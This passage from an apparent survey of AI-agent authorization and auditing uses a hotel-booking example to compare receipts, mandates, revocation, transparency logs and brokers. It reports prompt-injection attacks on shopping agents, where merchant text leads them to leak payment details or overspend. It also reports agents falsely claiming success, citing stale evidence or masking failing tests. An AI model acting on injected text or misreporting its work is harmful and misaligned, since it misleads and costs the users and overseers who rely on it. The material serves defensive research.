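### Signing before the agent starts

Maya also has to trust the assistant's operator, which writes the model's instructions. The operator could later add "prefer our partner hotels" without telling her. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a receipt that the user signs before the agent starts. The protocol has four steps.

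1. Software prepares a receipt with the allowed and denied actions, prohibitions that the operator can't override, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions.
2. Maya signs it with her own key. The operator can't sign for her.
3. The software publishes the receipt to an append-only log, where nobody can change or remove an entry undetected. The log's clock, not Maya's, determines when she signed.
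4. The agent starts, and it must verify the receipt before it acts.

The scope cannot contain natural language, so Maya again could not include "quiet". To help her write the scope, Nelson suggests first running the agent in a sandbox, a test environment with no real access. The software records everything the agent tries to use, and Maya reviews a plain-language summary before signing. This is more realistic than asking her to predict what a booking agent needs. But if the agent reads a malicious web page during the trial, the attacker's requests could end up in the draft scope, and Maya would have to notice them.

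A person can use the hash to detect a change in the instructions only if they can see what the model actually received. The operator controls that, and could show an auditor the original text while giving the model another. Nelson's claim that anyone can prove from the log that an operator departed from its instructions, without trusting anybody else, is therefore too strong. An optional field for measurements from secure hardware could narrow this gap. Another lists trusted sources of instructions, so that software can reject an action prompted by a web page. But software can't reliably tell which sentence caused an action, because a language model reads all its input together.

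Nelson works for Authproof, which offers a hosted version of the protocol. The tenth revision of this individual draft expires on 15 December 2026.

### Enforcing a mandate on each action

A signed mandate limits an agent only if something checks it before the agent acts. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) puts that check in a proxy between agents and their MCP servers. The servers accept connections only from the proxy, so an agent can't bypass it. Racioppi modelled the mandate on the contract of the same name in Italian civil law, so that lawyers and auditors can understand it too.

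Each permission in a mandate names a tool, limits on its inputs, an optional quota, and one of three levels of oversight: "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". The limits may use only simple tests, such as a number range or a list of allowed values. Maya could allow payments of up to $400 automatically, require confirmation between $400 and $600, and set a total quota of $600. For each call, the proxy verifies the mandate chain and reaches one of three decisions without a language model:

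- Permit, if an "auto" permission covers the call.
- Ask a person, if a "confirm" permission covers it.
- Deny, in every other case.

Applying the rules in that order can let an "auto" permission override a prohibition. Suppose Maya allows hotel payments automatically but adds a "forbid" permission for one hotel chain. A payment to that chain matches both, and the proxy permits it because the "auto" permission comes first. To prevent this, either whoever writes the mandate must keep the permissions from overlapping, or the rules must give prohibitions priority, as Nelson's receipts do.

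*Mandato* is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements. He plans to test whether the proxy's delay stays within 5% of a typical tool's running time for 95% of automatic decisions. The design so far covers only one organisation's mandates, so it would suit the booking company's internal tools better than the whole Lisbon chain.

### Manipulated purchases with valid signatures

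An attacker who can't change a mandate may still influence what the agent buys under it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested prompt injection on an implementation of AP2's human-present process and found that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it. The evaluation had only ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a larger test using the unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2.0 and 51 fictional customers. The attacker was a merchant who wrote misleading product descriptions.

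| What the merchant's text made the agent do | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch another customer's payment details | 50 | 90% |
| Create a signed cart that didn't match the products and prices shown | 50 | 56% |
| Choose a dearer product because of a false claim, for example that the cheaper one was discontinued | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample software's default model, and the third is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three come from the final round of a search for effective wording, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 90%. They therefore apply to an attacker who can practise against an undefended system.

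The false claim was the hardest attack to prevent because it contained no instruction for the model to reject. It succeeded 23.3% to 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models, 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. Model choice matters, but a hotel or card company can't choose the model behind Maya's assistant.

Filtering what the user types doesn't help either. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it in, but followed the same sentence in all 12 trials when it read it on a web page.

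The sample software left the mandates' limits empty, so the main test doesn't show how well a carefully written mandate works. Louck and colleagues partly addressed this by applying a list of allowed payees and a price ceiling to manipulated purchases from another experiment. The list rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and the ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

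They also built a defence that records what the merchant displayed and compares the signed cart with it. This defence and a separate safeguard for payment details stopped the first two attacks without false alarms. The defence accepted all 68 carts produced by the false claims, because the agent had bought a real product at its displayed price. Similarly, if a web page falsely stated that a quiet $300 hotel had closed, Maya's agent could book a noisy one for $380 without breaking any limit.

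### Screens that mislead the person signing

Manipulation can also begin before Maya signs. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and will be away when the agent buys it. A malicious merchant claims that the checkout may need "headroom" up to $80, and its quote tool leaves out the payee. The shopping agent drafts a mandate that allows up to $80 and doesn't restrict who receives the money. A smaller agent within it compares each draft with the user's request, but a software update has made this check too lenient. The screen shows a camera expected to cost $50, with the rest as headroom, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

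A screen can also show one amount while the device signs another. In an example from the AP2 documentation, the agent sends the wallet two objects, one with the text to display ("USD 150.00") and one with the mandate to sign (15000 cents). An attacker who controlled the agent could change only the mandate, and a wallet that didn't compare the two would show Maya the wrong amount.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface sign only the bytes it displayed, show the exact maximum, and state clearly when a mandate doesn't restrict payees. It should reject a maximum above the user's own limit, and a merchant's text should never justify raising that limit. To do this, the surface has to get Maya's limit directly from her, for instance from a box where she types "$600". If the figure comes from the agent, the surface is only comparing the agent's draft with the agent's own account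 of what she wants.

### Asking too often

Even an accurate screen fails if Maya approves everything without reading it. For false claims like the one about the discontinued product, Louck and colleagues propose asking the user whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. In their test, this rule flagged all 68 manipulated purchases. Of the 24 legitimate purchases where the more expensive product was the right choice, it interrupted all 16 with no stated budget and none of the eight with one.

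They conclude that a stated budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing protection. But their rule treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount, so an attacker can raise spending to the limit without triggering a prompt. With a $600 budget, Maya would get no prompt when a false claim moved her from a $300 hotel to one at $590.

Racioppi would let Maya decide in advance which actions need confirmation. When an action needs it, the screen shows the proposed action beside the clause of the mandate that triggered the question, so she doesn't have to interpret raw data. An agent that delegates to another can't change "confirm" to "auto". *Agent Authenticator* also lists the actions that need fresh approval, and ties each approval to a specific action so an agent can't reuse it for a different one.

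Neither the AP2 experiments nor *Mandato* tested whether real people notice a bad request. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. Those figures wouldn't reveal careless approval, since someone who approves everything in two seconds would score well on both. A better test would mix some wrong mandates in with the genuine ones and count how many people refuse them.

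## Cancelling authority and keeping evidence

Maya may change her mind even after carefully approving a mandate. Suppose she cancels the trip at 10:01 on Wednesday, just after the booking agent has received its token. Her authorization server receives the cancellation immediately, but the payment agent will still accept the token unless it has some way to detect the cancellation.

### How long a cancelled token keeps working

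The simplest way to cancel an agent's authority is to stop issuing it tokens and let the current one expire. This takes up to five minutes with a five-minute token and up to a day with a 24-hour token. But the server would have to issue 672 five-minute tokens, rather than three 24-hour ones, to keep one agent authorised from 10:00 on Wednesday until 18:00 on Friday. The agent also has to stop work whenever it can't reach the server for a new token.

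A status list makes longer lifetimes safer. The server publishes a file with one bit for each token and changes the bit when somebody cancels that token. Each token contains the file's address and its own position in the list. A list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The payment agent downloads the whole list, so the server doesn't learn which token the agent is checking. But copies go out of date. If the server publishes a list every five minutes and the payment agent keeps each copy for five minutes, the agent may download the old list just before the new one appears. A cancelled token could then keep working for ten minutes.

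The payment agent can instead query the server to check whether a token is still active, which RFC 7662 calls token introspection. The answer is current, but every call then depends on the server, and the server's operator can see where and when agents use their tokens.

Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, the server sends subscribed receivers a signed notice of a cancellation, which normally arrives within seconds. If the connection has failed, the payment agent receives nothing, just as it would if nothing had been cancelled. The server can send regular test messages so that the payment agent can tell the two cases apart and refuse tokens when the messages stop.

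The table shows the longest delay if Maya cancels immediately after the server issues the token. It doesn't include clock differences, which could add a minute or so where expiry sets the limit.

| Method | Five-minute token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
| Status list, published every 5 minutes and kept for 5 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Server lookup for every call | Almost none | Almost none |
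| Server lookup, with answers kept for 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Pushed notice, connection working | Seconds | Seconds |
| Pushed notice, connection broken and nobody notices | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
| Pushed notice, tokens refused after 2 minutes of silence | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

This status list doesn't help with five-minute tokens, which may expire before the list reaches the receiver. For a payment, a lookup seems worth the extra round trip. The payment agent should do the lookup just before it sends the money, because an A2A task can stay open for hours while a hotel confirms a room, and Maya may cancel in the meantime. None of these methods recovers money that the agent has already sent.

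### Stopping the grants below a cancelled one

Cancelling Maya's grant should also end the assistant's grant to the booking agent and any grants below that. If the assistant hires ten agents and each of them hires ten more, Maya's grant has 110 descendants. Sending a notice about each one is possible, but it is easier for each receiver to check the grant it receives and all the grants above it. When an agent at the bottom makes a call, the receiver checks three grants and refuses the call if any has been cancelled. If it checked only the last grant, it would miss Maya's cancellation.

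A single authorization server can handle this well if it records which token came from which. It can also copy an identifier for Maya's approval into every token derived from that approval, and publish one status for them all. With identity chaining, each company's server has to pass the cancellation to the next. If the booking company's server checks the assistant's server for updates every five minutes, and the payment company's server checks the booking company's just as often, the cancellation can take ten minutes to reach the payment company.

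Offline chains make this harder because nobody has a list of the descendants. The assistant can sign a grant to the booking agent without contacting Maya's software, so her software may have no record of the payment agent and be unable to notify it. To address this, Maya's original grant can include an address where her software publishes the grant's status. All receivers get this address because the grant is passed down the chain, but they must go online to check the status.

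As a compromise, the booking agent can fetch a signed, dated statement that Maya's grant is still in force and send it with the payment request. If the payment agent accepts statements up to five minutes old, a cancelled grant works for at most five more minutes, and the payment agent doesn't have to contact anyone. Some web servers use the same method to show that nobody has revoked their certificates. With either approach, the payment agent has to refuse a payment when it can't get a recent status. Otherwise, an attacker who blocks the connection can keep Maya's cancelled grant working until Friday evening.

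### When a signing key leaks

If a thief copies the booking agent's private key, cancelling one grant is not enough, because the thief can use every other grant made to that key. The booking company has to do four things.

1. It removes the public key from its published list and contacts receivers directly, since they may have stored a copy.
2. It asks for the cancellation of every grant made to the key, and cancels every grant signed with it.
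3. It creates a new key pair and introduces it with a different key that the thief never reached. The leaked key can't vouch for the new one, because the thief could use it to introduce a key too.
4. It works out the last time it can be sure that the key was safe, and reviews everything signed since then.

The damage a thief can do depends on whose key leaked. A thief with the booking agent's key can request payments within that agent's $400 grant. A thief with the assistant's key can hire other agents within Maya's $600 limit. A thief with Maya's own key can sign new grants with any limits the payment company will accept.

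A stolen key also casts doubt on past actions. Suppose the booking company knows that its key was safe at 09:00 on Monday and discovers the theft at noon on Thursday. Either the agent or the thief could have signed Wednesday's request for $380. A request dated the previous Friday is doubtful too, because the thief could have written it on Tuesday and backdated it. It remains good evidence only if an independent party recorded it before 09:00 on Monday.

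The internet draft *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) recommends replacing keys routinely and requires anyone checking a receipt to use the signer's current keys. This stops a thief from using a key that its owner has withdrawn, but it also makes genuine older receipts fail verification after every routine replacement. An archive should keep old public keys, with the dates when each was valid, and rely on independent evidence of when each record was signed.

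### Why an agent's own log proves little

Suppose the payment went through at 10:01:20, and Maya says she had already cancelled, but the booking company's log shows no cancellation. The company could have deleted the entry, changed its time or written the whole log that afternoon. Signing the log doesn't help much, because the company has the key and can sign a new version. The log may still be useful to the company's own engineers, who have no reason to suspect it.

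*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each participant record its own part of an interaction. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Her own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all handled the request. Without linked records from all three, she can't tell which one made the mistake, so she doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

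They propose four kinds of record:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for and approved.
- Action records contain the calls that took effect, as the service received them and not as the agent reported them.
- Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom.
- Authorization transition records show when permissions started, changed or ended.

All four records share a task identifier, and each can point to the event that led to it. To investigate Maya's complaint, an auditor would compare the transition record of her cancellation with the action record of the payment. The auditor would also need to know when the notice reached the payment company, because otherwise the company might take the blame for a delay at Maya's server.

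An independent service can store these records, or each company can keep its own and send copies over its existing connection to the company it is dealing with. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the second arrangement requires more trust in the companies. Still, if Maya's side has a copy, the booking company can't change the original without being detected. No arrangement helps if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the companies agree on a false story.

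### Append-only logs and SCITT

An append-only log makes it possible to detect changes even when one company runs the log. It usually relies on a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the records into a single value called the root. With four records and a hash function H, the log computes:

```
h1 = H(record 1)
h2 = H(record 2)
h3 = H(record 3)
h4 = H(record 4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)
h34 = H(h3, h4)
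root = H(h12, h34)
```

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of h4 and h12. Maya hashes her copy of record 3, combines the result with h4, combines that with h12, and checks that the answer matches the signed root. For a log with about a million records, the proof has 20 hashes, totalling 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order.

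The operator could still show Maya one version of the log and an auditor another, with a valid root for each. To detect this, the people who rely on the log have to compare the roots they received or get independent witnesses to sign them. A log also can't reveal that a company never submitted a record.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) turns this technique into a general service. The IETF defines its architecture in RFC 9943. Its original purpose was to track claims about products, such as a supplier's statement that a software release has passed its security tests. It works in four steps.

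1. The supplier signs a statement.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks who signed it and whether it meets the service's registration policy.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which contains a signed inclusion proof.
4. The supplier passes on the statement with the receipt, and a customer can check both without contacting the service.

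The payment company could register its record of the $380 payment with a SCITT service. Nelson's approval receipts similarly use a public log before work starts. Kühlewind and Birkholz combine SCITT with remote attestation, in which hardware or another trusted component provides evidence of what software a machine is running. Attestation helps an auditor judge whether a record came from the expected system, and the SCITT receipt shows that the record existed when the service registered it.

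The receipt can't prove that a record was unchanged before registration, so a company that delays registration for a day has a day to rewrite the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to register important records before the records leave their systems, or as soon as the network allows. For important actions, they recommend using several transparency services and checking that their logs agree, in case an attacker takes over one of the services.

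### Receipts that both sides sign

A receipt signed only by the payment agent contains only that agent's account of the call. xkumakichi's format lets the caller also sign the same text. For the Lisbon payment, the receipt would identify the booking agent as the caller and the payment agent as the agent that did the work. It would also contain the tool's name, hashes of the request and result, the completion time, how long the call took, and whether it succeeded. The payment agent sends this text to the booking agent's signing software, which returns a signature without releasing the private key.

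If both signatures are valid, neither company can easily deny that it accepted the record. But the booking agent may have signed without checking the result, and two dishonest companies can sign a receipt for a payment that never happened. If one operator controls both keys, the second signature adds no independent evidence. The payment agent chooses the time on the receipt, so a dispute about timing needs an outside timestamp. The caller's signature is optional because the caller may disagree with the record, but xkumakichi considers it a security mistake to give receipts with one signature the same weight as those with two.

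An outsider could guess the hashed contents, as with AP2's checkout hashes. If only the amount is unknown and it is at most $400, there are 40,000 possibilities in whole cents, so the agents should add a salt to the request before hashing it.

xkumakichi also wants agents to use past receipts when choosing tools. This creates another risk, because if one caller produced most of the receipts for a tool, that caller's faults or dishonesty can distort the tool's reputation.

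### Testing a co-signed record of delegation

Liu and Yu built a system that records an agent's output and the delegations behind it. They designed it to show which operator released an output and whether each operator in the chain agreed to the delegation.

The operator's software hashes the exact bytes of the output that the agent releases, then signs a record containing the hash, the operator's name, an expiry time and a nonce. The model never has the key or fills in the signed fields, so planted instructions could lead it to write something harmful but couldn't make it sign a false record. A receiver looks up the operator's public key, checks the record and hashes the output again to confirm that it matches.

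The study compared three designs for recording delegations. The first is a signed linked list, in which each record contains the hash of its parent and only the child's operator signs it. The second replaces the parent's hash with a Merkle root over all earlier records, but still only the child's operator signs. The third is a co-signed graph, in which both operators sign whenever a task passes from one company to another. Both signatures cover the hash of the parent's record and all of the child's fields, so nobody can move them to a different delegation. Each record also states its depth in the chain, which reveals missing records.

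The designs differ most when somebody steals a key:

| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Linked list or Merkle design | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child operator's | Claim a parent that never delegated the task | Succeeds | Fails |
| The parent operator's | Change the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| One operator's | Rewrite a series of steps within that company | Succeeds | Succeeds |
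| Both operators' | Invent a delegation between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Liu and Yu prove the result for the child's key by showing that a thief could succeed against the co-signed graph only by forging the parent's signature or breaking the hash function. With the other designs, the thief always succeeds because the hash of the parent's record isn't secret.

The extra signature requires the parent's operator to be online, and the delegation fails if the operator refuses to sign or doesn't answer. The signed text also includes the hash of the child's output, so the parent can sign only after the child has finished the work. This makes the signature work better as a receipt than as advance permission. If Maya's assistant rejected the booking, its operator could refuse to sign, and the booking company would have no complete record of work it had done.

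The design relies on four assumptions:

- The operator's software honestly signs what the agent releases.
- Private keys stay secret, except in the tests of stolen keys.
- A registry admits only approved operators.
- The verifying software makes every required check.

The registry is the hardest of these to provide among strangers. If registration were open to anyone, an attacker could register a new company and sign valid records for it. The design therefore suits a group of companies with a shared admission process better than agents that find each other through Agent Cards.

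Liu and Yu tested the verifying software on 27,000 chains with faults such as missing, moved or altered records, and it rejected all of them. They present this as a test of their code, not of the cryptography. On a laptop, checking a chain of depth five took on average 24.3 microseconds for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle design and 499.2 for the co-signed graph.

A more realistic test used an A2A agent, an MCP tool and a Llama 3.1 model, all on one computer. Each design was tested on 30 tasks. In each task, the calling program read the agent's card and sent the agent a job, and the agent used the tool and wrote an answer. The co-signed graph added 42 milliseconds to the average task and the linked list added 55. The linked list does less work, so its longer delay suggests that much of the difference is ordinary variation. Separate timings for the graph are more useful. Creating the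 evidence took 11.6 milliseconds and verifying it took 16.7, compared with 681 for the model to write its answer. The graph's evidence took up 2,096 bytes, 228 more than the linked list's.

They also ran the co-signed graph on three Amazon servers in separate data-centre zones. All 1,000 valid chains passed. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 5.0, without TLS, a key management service or a model. The system rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a cancelled key. However, each verifier keeps its own list of cancelled keys, and a company that adopted the prototype would have to add a way to send cancellations to other verifiers and a way to replace keys in normal operation.

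### The IETF's AUDIT session

Companies can combine records only if they agree on a format. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group to develop such a format (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The request listed six existing groups whose technology overlaps with the proposal, including those for OAuth, WIMSE and SCITT. The IETF turned down the request on 6 July, but an AUDIT session took place at its San Francisco meeting in November.

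The 90-minute IETF agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It included use cases for consumers, companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. It also set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. The IETF doesn't appear to have published a decision on a working group by early December.

Kühlewind was also due to speak on the difference between logging and auditing. In her draft with Birkholz, ordinary logs record isolated events, such as "payment executed", while auditing connects such an event to what the user wanted, who delegated the task and which permissions applied at the time.

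The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated in May proposed an architecture, common record formats, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice for operators. It left auditing policies and compliance rules to others. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at a company that develops credential delegation, replied that shopping agents often use websites where the only login evidence is a session cookie. He asked for receipts that work without OAuth and for guidance on delegation chains that include such sites. Kühlewind answered that the architecture should also work with other authorization systems, but that how delegation chains fit together was outside the group's scope. So even if the IETF forms the group, the group probably won't fix OAuth's actor chains.

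### Accountability and Maya's privacy

The records that help Maya get a refund also describe her private life. Flanagan worries about tracking, but considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design creates a tracking risk because one identifier follows a task from company to company. The chain of earlier participants can also reveal who else worked on Maya's request. Even if a transparency log contains only hashes, each entry shows that something happened at a particular time.

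One suggested protection is for companies to keep conversations in their own systems and register only hashes. They can also encrypt the task identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, use a different identifier for each service, or replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code when a task leaves the company.

These protections slow investigations because an auditor needs several companies to cooperate before seeing the whole chain. If one company has deleted its record, the hash in the log shows only that a record once existed. For a $380 hotel booking, the added privacy seems worth these drawbacks. A dispute would need the grants, the payment request, the cancellation and their times, but rarely the chat in which Maya explained why she was going to Lisbon. A company could delete that chat soon after the trip and keep the payment records until the deadline for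 disputes has passed. The case for keeping complete records with an independent service is stronger for large business transfers, which involve more money and whose records contain less about anyone's private life.

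## Testing what signatures stop and what they miss

The main objection to relying on signed calls is that an agent under prompt injection signs the attacker's request as readily as Maya's. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) writes that a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie". If instructions planted on a hotel's web page lead the booking agent to send Maya's $380 to a different account, the signed request can still be valid, new and within the agent's $400 limit.

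The same thing can happen without an attacker. Language models sometimes report that a tool call succeeded when it failed, and an agent will sign that report. Agents further down the chain may then treat it as fact. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), signing any record commits the signer to its accuracy but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

Signatures still keep out attackers who have no key, identify the agent that sent a harmful request and limit that agent's authority, but they don't protect the agent's choices from manipulation. In *Whispers of Wealth*, a hidden instruction in a product description put the attacker's product first in all ten trials, and every mandate stayed valid. Four larger studies from 2026 measured how much a misled or malicious agent can get past a receiver and which further checks stop it.

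### Evidence that the agent can't write

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), makes an agent back up its factual claims with records that somebody else wrote. In the paper's running example, one agent asks another to refund $120 and claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. PCM handles such a claim in five steps.

1. The agent sends each tool call to a signer, a separate service that the agent can't control. The signer applies the operator's policy, asks a person for approval if the policy requires it, and records the call in an append-only log.
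2. For calls that matter, another outside service runs the call and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs a call itself, the log marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. To send a message, the agent lists its claims and attaches the log records that support them, with proofs that the records are in the log.
4. The signer adds the time and a nonce, then signs the message. The agent never holds a signing key.
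5. The receiver checks everything offline, using a public key for the signer that it already trusts.

The receiver gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is *proven* if records written by someone other than the agent establish it. It is *unproven* if it has no evidence, rests only on the agent's own report, or can't be matched to a record with certainty. It is *failed* if it is malformed, its evidence doesn't verify, or no record supports it. One failed claim is enough for the receiver to reject the whole message. If no claim failed but some are unproven, the receiver should treat the unproven ones only as the sender's word.

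PCM covers only four kinds of claim: that a set of software tests passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a particular internet host, and that it wrote a particular file. The rules for each are strict because an agent chooses the names of its own calls. It could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval to support a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: the approval, the question Alice answered, and the call the question was about. The receiver also rejects any claim based on the test command `pytest || true`, which reports success whether or not the tests pass.

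PCM also has its own chain of grants. The first grant exists only if a person approved its exact terms, and each later one can only narrow it. This would work poorly for the Lisbon booking. The receiver requires the same signer's key on the message and on every grant, so Maya's assistant and the booking agent would have to share a signer even though they belong to different companies. A first grant lasts at most 24 hours, so Maya would have to approve three to cover the 56 hours until Friday evening, and she couldn't cancel any of them.

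### The benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file writes and recorded approvals. Of these, 712 contained a lie. The other 214 were 83 ordinary honest messages, 60 honest messages without their evidence, 36 true claims backed only by the agent's own report, and 35 true claims written in unusual ways. The labels came from what had happened in each run, not from any verifier's opinion.

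The table shows how many lies each receiver accepted. "RFC 9421" here includes a five-minute time limit and a list of used nonces.

| What the lie concerned | Lies | Plain A2A | RFC 9421 | SCITT | AP2 | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event: it never happened, failed, or involved something else | 192 | 192 | 192 | 182 | 146 | 0 |
| The evidence: altered, misplaced or borrowed records | 265 | 265 | 265 | 113 | 208 | 0 |
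| Authority: widened, expired or forged permission | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 21 | 0 |
| Delivery: replayed messages | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| Encoding, and nine others | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 83 | 0 |
| Freshness: a true event that somebody later undid | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 712 | 712 | 682 | 550 | 504 | 10 |

Plain A2A accepted every lie because it does not check what a message claims. Adding a signed Agent Card made no difference to the result, since the card correctly identified the lying agent.

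RFC 9421 signatures stopped 30 of the 50 replays. Of the 20 that got through, ten arrived after the receiver had restarted with an empty nonce list, and ten were so old that the receiver no longer had a record of them. Signatures did not prevent other kinds of lies, because the sender could sign those too.

SCITT receipts, which show that a record is in a trusted log, stopped 162 lies, mostly those involving altered records, missing records, or proofs from a different log. But SCITT has no rule that links a claim to a record, so a genuine record of one event could accompany a false claim about another.

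AP2 mandates stopped 69 of the 90 lies about authority. They contain nothing about tests, hosts or files, so all 450 lies on those subjects got through. The total of 504 accepted lies is probably too low. AP2 rejected 63 false approvals only because the dataset lacked values that the AP2 model needed, and Ghosh's best estimate of a faithful count is 553. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which works similarly, accepted 509.

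A receiver that accepted only messages that passed all three checks (AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421) still accepted 365 of the lies, or 51.3%. It also rejected 16 of the 83 honest messages, eight of them because AP2 can't represent one agent delegating to another.

PCM rejected 626 lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. A developer tired of warnings might write software that treats "unproven" as good enough, which would then accept 86 lies.

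### Stale evidence and two failed predictions

All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on genuine but outdated records. In five, tests passed, somebody changed the code, the tests failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. A PCM claim means only that something happened at some point, and the sender chooses which records to show. A hotel booking would have the same problem, because a record that a room was free at 09:00 stays genuine after another guest takes the room at 09:30.

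The receiver can reduce this risk by refusing evidence older than a few minutes, or by hashing the file it holds. Ghosh has also designed, but not tested, a format in which the sender must include every record since the claimed event. Each record adds about 1 kilobyte.

Before the first run, Ghosh wrote down four predictions. Two of them failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| PCM accepts no lies | Failed: it accepted 10 |
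| PCM proves at least 99% of honest claims with outside evidence | Failed: it proved 76 of 78, or 97.4% |
| Every claim backed only by the agent's own report stays unproven | Held for all 72 |
| Two separately written verifiers always agree | Held for all 926 messages |

The two honest claims that were not proven came from web requests that got a "404 not found" reply. Each time, the agent had reached the host, as it said, but the log recorded the call as a failure.

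The 97.4% figure leaves out the 35 true claims written in unusual ways. PCM accepted only five of those, left 12 unproven and rejected 18. One reason for rejection was writing a whole number as `12000.0`. Software that builds these messages must follow the format exactly, or receivers will reject honest agents' claims.

A typical message with one claim is 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Checking a message typically takes 0.8 or 1.2 milliseconds, depending on the verifier. The sender also waits about a second for the log to publish a signed root that covers its latest records, though this extra size and delay wouldn't matter much for a hotel payment.

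### How far to trust the comparison

Ghosh designed the protocol, wrote its reference software, chose the categories of lies and built the benchmark. The first version of PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Thirteen of those did not involve stale evidence, and in six of the thirteen the sender cited an approval for a smaller or different action, such as a $5 approval for a $50 request. Ghosh fixed these faults, added 47 messages to test the fixes, and ran the benchmark again. The fixes improved the protocol, but the final score comes from a benchmark that Ghosh had already used to revise it.

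The rival protocols had no such chance to improve. Ghosh modelled them from their specifications, without running their software, and added them after seeing PCM's results. Many of the lies also fall outside what those protocols are designed to check. RFC 9421 doesn't cover whether software tests passed, so its 682 mostly reflects its scope. The benchmark is convincing evidence for the narrower claim that extra signatures from the sender don't establish what the sender did. It is weak evidence for how often PCM would fail against lies chosen by someone else.

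PCM also makes the signer a new point of failure. Anyone who stole its key could forge messages, grants and log entries. If the booking company runs the signer, the payment company has to trust the booking company, as it does with identity chaining. The records cover only the agent's own actions, so they could show that the booking agent reached the hotel's website, but not that the hotel exists.

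### Confining a hijacked agent

A different reply to the objection is to assume that the attacker controls the model completely and to restrict what the agent can do. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, apply that standard to four threats:

- Planted text leads an agent to misuse authority that it legitimately holds (the confused deputy).
- A thief copies an agent's token and uses it elsewhere.
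- Planted text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task requires.

In their default settings, three of the four widely used tools examined, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in protection against any of the threats. The fourth, MCP, had partial protection against stolen tokens, because each token names the server it is for. None of the first three is presented as handling authorization, so the missing protection is less a flaw than a job left to the developer. Only the LangGraph result comes from running the software, with a scripted agent in place of a model. The CrewAI and AutoGen results come from inspecting their code, and the MCP result comes from reading its July 2026 authorization rules.

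Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that sits between agents and their tools. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token with narrower limits, which works only with the receiving agent's workload identity. The broker checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model. It blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with an ordinary shared token, compared with 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

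The average of 1.5 reflects the size of the simulated tasks, and an agent whose job needs 200 actions would still expose 200. The more useful result is that exposure doesn't grow when a company adds tools. The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but this adds little because a random guess has practically no chance against the code that protects them.

The confused-deputy result also needs careful interpretation. The broker checks only whether the grant permits an action, so it can stop a misled agent only when the attacker wants an action the grant doesn't permit.

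Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code. They tested the broker without a live model and haven't connected it to any of the tools they criticise.

### Forbidding harmful combinations

A hijacked agent can also do harm by combining actions that are each permitted. The booking agent may need to read Maya's travel documents and to send messages to hotels. Together, these permissions let it send her passport to a stranger. Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, keeps a record of the session outside the model, and a gateway allows an action only if it meets six conditions:

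1. The agent has a verified identity in the delegation chain.
2. The action is within the agent's narrowed permissions and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
3. The action belongs to this task and session.
4. A person has approved it, if its likely impact is high.
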